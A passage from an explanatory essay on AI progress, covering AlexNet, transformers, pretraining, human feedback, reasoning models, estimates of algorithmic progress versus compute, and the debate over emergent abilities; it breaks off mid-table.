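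The design of convolutional networks came from biology. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, and others that keep responding if the edge moves a little. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a 1979 network, which he did not train by backpropagation. LeCun and colleagues added backpropagation in 1989, and by 1996 NCR's cheque-reading machines included a system from their group at Bell Laboratories. Other researchers ran convolutional networks on graphics processors several years before AlexNet.

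ImageNet was a much harder test. Contestants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program then guessed five categories for each new photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and only one team did in 2012.

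That team's error rate is usually given as 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Both figures are right, but the team used extra training data to reach the lower one. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent and an average of five had 16.4. They reached 15.3 by adding two networks first trained on the entire ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. The winning scores in the table use only the contest's own data. Those up to 2014 come from the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the last comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

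| Year | Winning top-5 error | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

A trained person gets about 5 per cent of the images in the ImageNet test wrong. The best system's error rate fell by four times as many percentage points in 2012, when AlexNet won, as it had the year before, but the falls in 2014 and 2015 were proportionally larger. AlexNet looks more like the start of a period of faster progress, in which other groups improved the same kind of network, than a single breakthrough.

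The paper also reports what several design choices contributed to the 2012 result. A small test network reached a given accuracy in a sixth of the time when it used a simpler unit, which passes on positive totals unchanged. Spreading a larger network over two graphics processors reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, adjusting units by the activity of their neighbours reduced it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring results reduced it by 0.3. Without "dropout", which switches off half the units in some layers at random during training, the network fitted its training pictures too closely. The three measured reductions in error add up to 2.7 points, but even a single network was 8 points ahead of the runner-up. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from training a large, deep convolutional network on a great deal of data.

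None of that was a new principle. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who had doubted that neural networks could compete, wrote in Communications of the ACM that the main design features were the same as in the 1980s. He gave much of the credit to labelled data and to graphics processors, which the video game industry had paid to develop. Krizhevsky and colleagues largely agree, calling the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

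By the strict test, AlexNet improved a poor result. The case for calling it more than that rests on what people believed beforehand. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, most vision researchers had assumed that no program could learn to classify natural photographs just by seeing labelled examples. The best hand-designed entry of 2012 was also slightly worse than the winner of 2011, so the hand-designed approach may have been near its limit, though one year without progress is weak evidence of that.

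### Attention and the transformer

The recurrent networks that led machine translation before 2017 read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a summary of the earlier words. Attention lets a network look back at particular words instead of relying on the summary alone.

Bar-Hillel's example shows how attention works. A boy is looking for his toy box, and the box is in the pen. In a transformer, every word produces three lists of numbers, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) and most other textbooks call its query, key and value. To process "pen", the program multiplies the numbers in its query by the matching numbers in the key of each available word, then adds up the products to get a score for that word. If "toy" scores 2 and "boy" scores 0, and the other words are ignored, the program raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 7.4 and 1. It divides each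 result by their total to get 88 per cent and 12 per cent, then mixes the values in those proportions. If the value for "toy" is 10 and for "boy" is 2, "pen" receives about 9, nearly all of it from "toy". Nobody has to write a rule about playpens, because backpropagation adjusts the weights that produce the queries, keys and values until the mixtures help the network predict well.

Attention was already in use when the transformer appeared. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) added it to a recurrent network that translated German into English. This raised the network's score by 2.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. Their transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, just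 over 2 points above the best earlier result.

That is a modest gain for the most influential design in the field. The 2015 system gained 2.1 points just from replacing words missing from its vocabulary. The languages, tests and starting points differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a good reason not to judge an idea's importance by its first test score.

The more important gain was in speed. A recurrent network processes words one at a time, so a 1,000-word passage takes 1,000 consecutive steps. During training, a transformer can process all the words at once, which suits graphics processors well. The drawback is that it compares every word with every other, which makes a million pairs for 1,000 words. Vaswani and colleagues trained their English–French model in three and a half days on eight processors, using a small fraction of the computation that the best earlier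 models had needed. The transformer made it practical to train much larger models on much more text, though it did not make any previously impossible translation task possible.

### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a broad task with plentiful data before using it for specific tasks. For a language model, the broad task is predicting the next fragment of text, which requires no human labeling because the correct answer is already in the text.

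Predicting words was an old technique by then. Haigh recounts how, in the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM gave up on writing grammar rules and used the probability of one word following another. The group's best source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. Pretraining was familiar too. Schmidhuber had a version of it in 1991, and AlexNet's best score depended on networks that were trained on all of ImageNet and then adapted to the contest.

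OpenAI's new result, demonstrated with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, was that a model trained to predict enough text also learns many other skills. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. On many tests it did worse than programs built for that test alone, so judging progress by the best scores would often have made it look like a step backwards.

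But no translation program became able to answer history questions by getting better at translation. Refining specialist programs did not produce one set of weights that could do many unrelated tasks. Pretraining did, so it has a better claim than the transformer to have changed what was possible. However, this ability grew from model to model as OpenAI made its models larger, with very little change in method. If the breakthrough was discovering that scale would produce generality, it was a discovery about an existing method rather than a new method.

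### Human feedback and reasoning models

A model that only predicts text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. To correct this, developers have people compare pairs of answers. They then train a second network to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices, usually with a formula similar to the one for chess ratings. If two answers' scores differ by *d*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), which is 73 per cent when *d* is 1. The language model writes answers, the second network scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

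The second network can judge millions of answers after people have compared only thousands. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this later training as refining pretrained models into systems that reliably follow requests. That seems right, because GPT-3 could often give a good answer if the user phrased the request cleverly enough, and human feedback made it much easier to get one.

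OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which means training by reward, but did not publish the details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for its model R1. The model attempts the same mathematics problem several times, writing out its working at length, and a program checks the final answers, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training scales these differences, then makes every fragment of the correct attempts more likely and every fragment of the wrong ones less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to check its work and try other approaches, because attempts that do so are more often right.

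Reasoning models also built on familiar ideas. AlphaGo had learned from wins and losses, and researchers had found by 2022 that language models do better when asked to show their steps. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning raised the score of an early version of R1 from 15.6 to 71 per cent on an American mathematics contest. The starting score matters as much as the gain, because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes gets right, and this model could already solve some of the problems.

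### One breakthrough or many

At an event Quartz covered in 2018, the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued that deep learning was AI's only breakthrough so far. He called headline achievements in Go, chess and cancer diagnosis "mere applications" of it. James Somers had argued similarly in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), where he reduced AI to deep learning and deep learning to backpropagation.

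Lee and Somers each counted one breakthrough, but the Quartz article dates Lee's to 2012 and Somers dates his to 1986. Quartz also describes the 2012 event as the merger of two ideas, Fei-Fei Li's large collection of labelled pictures and the Toronto group's networks. Chess is a poor example of applied deep learning, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a neural network 15 years before AlexNet.

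Somers had the stronger argument, because every later system in this history trains by backpropagation, including those that appeared after he wrote. But later work can depend on an idea and still contain new ones. All these systems also depend on the stored program, yet that does not make EDSAC the only breakthrough in computing. In September 2017, three months after Vaswani and colleagues released their transformer paper, Somers also wondered whether researchers had got nearly all they could out of backpropagation and whether a plateau was coming.

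The people closest to the work could not reliably identify the next big idea either. Hinton told Somers that his capsules design "just has to be right", although it had not yet improved his results much. It never became a standard part of later systems.

Whether the history of AI looks like one breakthrough or a long series of small gains depends on how finely one divides the ideas. Counting only whole approaches to building programs gives one breakthrough, the change from rules that people write to weights that a procedure finds. Counting the ideas that textbooks name gives about seven. Counting every technique that measurably helped gives half a dozen in the AlexNet paper alone. Backpropagation can also be divided into the chain rule (which Leibniz had in 1676), a way to avoid repeating calculations, and the decision to apply both to networks.

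We can judge each idea by what current systems would lose without it. Language models that handle only text would lose almost nothing without convolution, so AlexNet, the convolutional network that changed the field in 2012, contributed little of its design to GPT-3. Without attention, developers could still train recurrent networks to predict text, but more slowly and probably with worse results. Pretraining and backpropagation stand out, because without pretraining developers would be back to one program per task, and without backpropagation they could not train a large network at all. This comparison assumes that nobody would have found a substitute for the missing idea, which is doubtful for backpropagation, since at least four people discovered it independently.

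The view that each step refined the last fits most of this history. It fits worst at the beginning, when researchers added a layer to the perceptron and found a practical way to train it, and later, when pretrained models turned out to handle many kinds of tasks.

### Wilkes's general learning program

Training on human feedback closely resembles the program that Wilkes could not see how to write, which would alter itself to win its operator's approval. But human feedback was not the missing idea, because yes-or-no verdicts carry so little information. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion fragments of text. Wilkes's operator, giving one verdict every ten seconds, would need some 95,000 years to supply one bit for each fragment.

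Pretraining supplied the knowledge, through something like the "unemotional" channel Turing wanted for his child machine, and backpropagation let the program alter itself. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe their approach as replacing the programmer with "a powerful general-purpose learning procedure". Backpropagation is therefore the strongest candidate for what Wilkes lacked, but it became a general learning program only when developers combined it with vast amounts of text and computing power.

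Today's systems still don't fully match the machine Wilkes imagined, which would go on learning from its operator. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before they release it, and Nguyen lists learning continually over long periods among the things AI systems still can't do.

### Results ahead of understanding

Researchers still lack a good theory even of the networks they build, though Samuel had expected machines to improve only as fast as people came to understand thinking. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that understanding "remains primitive" and that researchers found most training methods by trial and error. They add that the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago.

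Nguyen agrees about the present situation and tries to explain how it arose. Theory guides design in most engineering, but AI researchers can choose a score, train systems to raise it, keep whatever works and repeat, without knowing why it works. Larger models have also tended to do better, which has reduced the incentive to find out. People could trace every step of the older programs that followed written rules, but those programs failed outside narrow settings.

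The two papers differ over how much this will change. Simon and colleagues think a theory is already emerging. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information, since researchers can record every weight at every step of training. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and to formulas that predict a large model's error from the errors of smaller ones. Nguyen accepts that such results exist but stresses how few there are. He adds that what a large network computes may have no short description a person could follow. Simon and colleagues do not need to rule this out, because they want a theory of averages and totals, like the physics of gases, which does not track single molecules.

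Their favourite precedent is the steam engine, which worked before anyone had developed thermodynamics. They make the same claim about aeroplanes, whereas Armer said flight came from understanding lift. If they are right, some breakthroughs can be recognised only later, when a theory shows which parts of a working machine mattered. Any current count of the ideas behind AI would then be provisional, because a good theory might show that dropout, attention and a dozen other techniques all work for the same reason, or that deep learning is several different discoveries.

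## How much of the gain came from new ideas and how much from computing power

The number of ideas behind today's language models depends on how one divides them, so measuring their effect looks more promising than counting them. A method that gets the same result with half the computing power is equivalent to doubling the hardware. Researchers' several estimates on this basis don't agree well. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, their error bars range from a 1.1-fold yearly saving in computing power to a 300-fold one.

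### The scaling law

All these estimates need some account of what computing power achieves without new ideas. For language models the usual one is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many trained models and then use to predict the error of others. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the standard version in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

| Symbol | Meaning | Hoffmann's estimate |
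|---|---|---|
| *L* | Loss, the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text | |
| *N* | Number of weights in the network | |
| *D* | Number of text fragments in the training data | |
| *E* | Error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data | 1.69 |
| *A*, *B* | Constants that set the size of the other two terms | 406.4 and 410.7 |
| α, β | Exponents that set how quickly those terms shrink | 0.34 and 0.28 |

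The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, averaged over all the fragments. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of *e*⁻², or about 1 in 7. *E* is above zero because nobody can predict every word that a writer will choose.

For a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion fragments of text, the size term is 0.35 and the data term is 0.54, and the loss is 2.58. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, the terms fall to 0.16 and 0.28, and the loss to 2.13. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation. This increase halves the removable part of the error, which is the sum of the two terms, from 0.89 to 0.44. The curve is smooth, but each further halving takes about a hundred times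 as much computation as the last.

A new idea can replace some of this compute, even if it doesn't change the network. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more weights and little on more text. With 1.3 × 10²² operations, their advice gives 50 billion weights, 43 billion fragments and, by Hoffmann's formula, a loss of 2.22. Hoffmann's group later found that weights and text should grow at about the same rate, which for the same budget gives 5.8 billion weights, 370 billion fragments and a loss of 2.12. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a developer could have reached the loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

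### Effective compute

Researchers call savings like this algorithmic progress. To measure methods and computing power on one scale, they choose a base year and multiply a model's actual compute by the gain in efficiency since then. The product is the model's effective compute, the amount needed to get the same result with the base year's methods.

In the scaling law, better methods have the same effect as adding weights and data to the model. If they improve the use of weights at a yearly rate *a* and the use of data at a yearly rate *b*, then *t* years after the base year the effective number of weights is *N* × *e*^(*at*), the effective amount of data is *D* × *e*^(*bt*), and effective compute is actual compute times *e*^((*a*+*b*)*t*). For example, if a year's improvements make each weight count for 1.2 and each fragment of data for 2.5, effective compute triples on the same hardware.

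If compute grows fivefold in a year and the efficiency of methods grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Compute's share is then log 5/log 15, or 59 per cent. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, effective compute grows thirtyfold and compute's share is log 5/log 30, or 47 per cent. Doubling the estimate for efficiency is therefore enough to move compute's share from above half to below half, and the published estimates differ by much more than a factor of two.

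### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, provided the figure that most people start from. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mainly newspaper text. They added the two rates of improvement to the scaling law, tried about 90 versions of the formula, and preferred one that predicted the loss of held-back models well. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a reduction of a little under threefold a year.

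They estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Actual compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, which accounts for 58 per cent of the combined growth on a log scale. They also used a second method, which averages what each factor adds over every possible order of introducing the factors. It attributed between 60 and 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to compute.

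Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and that a study of falling prices for open models gives about threefold.

Some of the agreement may be luck. Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no saving of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, because nobody in 2014 trained a model with anything like the compute of 2023. Compute and methods also improved together, so their effects are as hard to separate here as they were in chess. Parker Whitfill found another problem, which is that the formula assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the best methods also tended to use the most compute, or the least, the formula attributes gains to the wrong factor, and the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. In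 Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho, who led the study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The essay also gives a wider interval for his own figure, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), his group tried again with test results instead of text prediction. A single benchmark covers too few years because models soon get nearly everything right, so the group fitted one scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale works much like chess ratings, with benchmarks as the opponents. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

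They then estimated how much compute raises capability when the methods stay fixed by comparing large and small models from the same family, which share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of *e*. Apart from gains due to compute, the best models of each period improved by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

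The best models gained 0.55 units a year. Subtracting the share the sixfold estimate gives to new ideas leaves about 0.25 for compute, which would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. This is consistent with other researchers' direct counts, which put the growth at four- to fivefold. But the sixfold estimate rests on twelve models. Using one model family at a time gives fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold a year.

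*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the highest figures. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to match a result falls after it is first achieved. For each level on a widely used index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and nearly sixtyfold a year on a weighted average.

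The individual lines vary widely. In the full results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one falls twofold a year and another 30,000-fold, each based on a handful of models. Epoch AI gives an example with an even less plausible result. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which works out at 5¹², or 244 million times a year. A critic argued that two inefficient models had inflated MIRI's result. Removing them lowered the average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. MIRI's overall guess is twentyfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

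Even if the figure is right, it measures how fast abilities spread, not how fast ideas improve. In distillation, researchers train a small model on the answers of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance for 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Researchers normally leave out the teacher's compute when they count the small model's, so the saving looks like the result of a better method, even though they had to train the teacher first.

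The table's last column gives the share of growth in effective compute that comes from actual compute, assuming actual compute grows fivefold a year. The bottom row is Ho's personal guess for all stages of training, which he says might change from day to day.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly saving | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 59% |
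| Benchmark scores stitched together | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 47% |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | 28–37% |
| Ho's overall guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 41% |

### Removing innovations one at a time

None of these estimates shows which ideas were responsible. One way to find out is to put an old component back into a modern network and measure how much more compute the network then needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small transformer of 3.6 million weights.

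Most of the effects were small. The network needed 17 per cent more compute with an older rule for what each unit passes on, and 44 per cent more with an older way of marking word order. Changing the schedule for the size of the weight corrections made a difference of less than 5 per cent. The largest effect, 87 per cent more compute, came from putting the step that keeps signals at a steady size after each layer's main calculation instead of before it.

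The effects also did not multiply. When the experimenters put four old components back at once, the separate results implied that the old network would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because none of its other parts suit the engine. Swapping parts one at a time therefore overstates the effect of each.

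They also compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent network before 2017. At small scale, a modern transformer with every improvement they tested needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test bring the total to about 76 times. Ho's estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

To find the rest, they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The removable part of the loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. This small difference in exponents implies a large difference in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

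Halving the removable error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with the budget. The experimenters measured that advantage at about 8 times at the higher of two error levels and 29 times at the lower, and estimated it at 77 times for 2017 budgets. A transformer with the old components restored reduced its error with added compute at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so the later improvements hardly affected how well the design scales.

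Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their trend figure for notable models of 2023 and far less than GPT-4 used, gives this division:

| Change | Saving in compute | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing weights and text, as Hoffmann's group advised | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

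The largest LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ operations, so the curve has to hold over another factor of 100,000. If the measured gap between the two slopes is off by up to a quarter in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Estimates of the transformer's slope also differ, and Hoffmann's group put it at 0.154 using different data. Researchers have spent years tuning large transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, which may make the transformer's advantage look larger than it is.

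The experiment also tests the transformer as a single idea. Researchers were already using attention with recurrent networks before 2017, but the LSTM in this comparison had none. The results therefore don't show how much of the 352-fold gain came from attention and how much from the rest of the design.

### Ideas that need compute

These results weaken the case that progress came from a steady supply of small ideas. The small ideas account for 12 per cent of the total, and a single change of design accounts for most of it. One idea can also produce the smooth trend in efficiency, so the trend isn't evidence of many. If an idea saves more as computing budgets grow, and budgets grow every year, then measured efficiency rises every year even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency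 grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

But the results don't support the single-breakthrough view either. On a small laboratory's machines, the transformer was only a good improvement. Most of its value came from compute that other people bought later. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses higher figures from an earlier version of the experiments, puts the total gain up to 2025 at 21,400 times, but at only 155 times if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

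Larger machines alone don't explain the gain either, since the same machines running LSTMs would have achieved much less. Counting operations understates the difference, because transformers also run faster than LSTMs on modern processors.

There may be no good way to divide the gain between new ideas and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) criticises the usual practice of treating capability as the quality of the methods times the amount of compute. It describes an opposite extreme, in which better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. In that case, the gain can't be divided, because improving the methods or adding compute would have achieved little without the other. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, because the small improvements did save a little compute at every scale anyone tested.

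Compute also affects which ideas people find. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so easily that somebody would notice. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A researcher with a small budget may therefore reject a good idea and keep a poor one.

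### Better data

All the statistical estimates count better training text as algorithmic progress, because a model that learns more from the same amount of text looks more efficient. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data is the main reason for these apparent efficiency gains. He attributes even the recent success of reinforcement learning partly to data, since a model must already be good enough to earn some reward before it can improve this way.

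In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text came from a far larger crawl of the web, which its makers had filtered with a program trained to recognise useful pages. At 10¹⁹ training operations, better text reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

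If the savings from the newest recipe and the newest text multiplied, together they would cut the computing needed by a factor of 44. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. They describe the two improvements as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. The gap between 15 and 44 suggests that the improvements overlap more than Patel and Han's description implies, much as the components of the transformer did.

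Experiments on small models may also overstate the value of good text. Patel and Han suggest that text quality matters more for a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large one can learn from almost anything. They add that better training recipes may have helped mainly by keeping very large runs from breaking down, which no experiment at this scale can detect.

If data did matter this much, that supports the case for incremental advances, because filtering web pages takes a lot of trial and error but no new principle. Filtering also has a limit, because most of these collections are selected from the same web archive.

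### Old tasks and new abilities

Every efficiency figure compares two methods on a task that both can do. For example, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute than in 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that the answer depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to matter little, but it may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, in which case new methods get nearly all the credit.

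Measures of efficiency work well for incremental advances but fail for the kind of advance that people who expect a single breakthrough have in mind. No amount of computing power would have taught a one-layer perceptron "exclusive or", so the computing power saved by adding a middle layer is undefined. A small measured share for new ideas therefore doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

The loss is similarly limited, because a developer can predict that it will fall from 2.58 to 2.13 without knowing whether the larger model will be able to do arithmetic. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining. Ho and a colleague estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with about ten times the compute, though these models also cost more to run. Reasoning training would probably have done little for a model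 as weak as GPT-2, so anyone who had the idea in 2019 would have found it hard to tell that it was a good one.

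## Whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly

GPT-3's arithmetic is the usual example of an ability that a scaling law did not predict. OpenAI trained the model in several sizes, and the smaller ones scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. The version with 13 billion weights did far better, although OpenAI had changed little except the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

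People who expect performance to rise smoothly have to explain jumps like this. So do people who expect a conceptual breakthrough, because the jumps needed no new idea.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. These are four of their examples:

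| Ability | First model to show it | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion weights | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

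On the last of these tasks, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the cause was its design, because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, later beat chance using about eight times as much compute. The researchers' explanation was plausible, but a larger model was enough to improve the result without a new design.

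Some techniques also work only on large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. A laboratory with smaller models would have had good reason to drop the technique, which reasoning models later learned to use unprompted.

Better training data or a different design can lower the threshold at which an ability appears, and Wei and colleagues did not claim that this threshold is fixed. One group found that training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, but another group soon got this training to work in smaller models of a different type.

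### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten fragments of text long and counts as right only if every fragment is right. If the model gets each fragment right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

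| Chance that each fragment is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The model's score on fragments rises more between the first two rows than between the last two. But its score on whole answers rises by 11 points and then by 49, so a researcher who looked only at whole answers would see almost no progress and then a sudden success. The loss on each fragment, −ln *p*, falls from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05. It shrinks by a factor of three and then four, so if the loss follows a scaling law, the two improvements would need roughly similar multiples of model size.

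Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will usually score zero on a test of 200 questions, and its developers may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Multiple-choice tests have a sharper threshold, because the model gets a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model that raises the right option's probability from 49 to 51 per cent goes from no points to one. Its Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

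Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted how many fragments of text they would have to change to correct each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict marking but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities Wei had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown under multiple choice disappeared when the team rescored the same tasks with the Brier score.

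Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately made an ability seem to appear suddenly by changing how they measured it. As small image networks were made larger, they reproduced photographs with steadily less error. But when the researchers counted a photograph as reproduced only if the error was below a cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

### What the scoring does not explain

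Wei and colleagues had already checked six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss improved as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They accepted that strict scoring can hide progress, but pointed out that knowing this didn't let anyone predict the size at which the score would rise, which is what developers want to know.

The strict score is also often the one that matters. A payroll program that gets nine digits of a ten-digit account number right still fails to pay the employee. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score depends on what people want, and say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

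Their account of multiple-choice tests also has a gap. A threshold on each question doesn't make the average score over a whole test jump, because models would normally cross the threshold on easy questions at much smaller sizes than on hard ones. If the average does jump, models must be crossing the threshold on many questions at about the same size, and something other than the scoring rule has to explain that. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness as contested.

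### Differences between training runs

Most of the graphs in this dispute show one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. Each run starts from random weights, so another random start might have given a different result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by repeating small runs hundreds of times.

In one experiment they taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random starts at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well to the longer numbers and others failing badly. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. In a simplified version, successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs 5 per cent:

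| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 22% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 39% |
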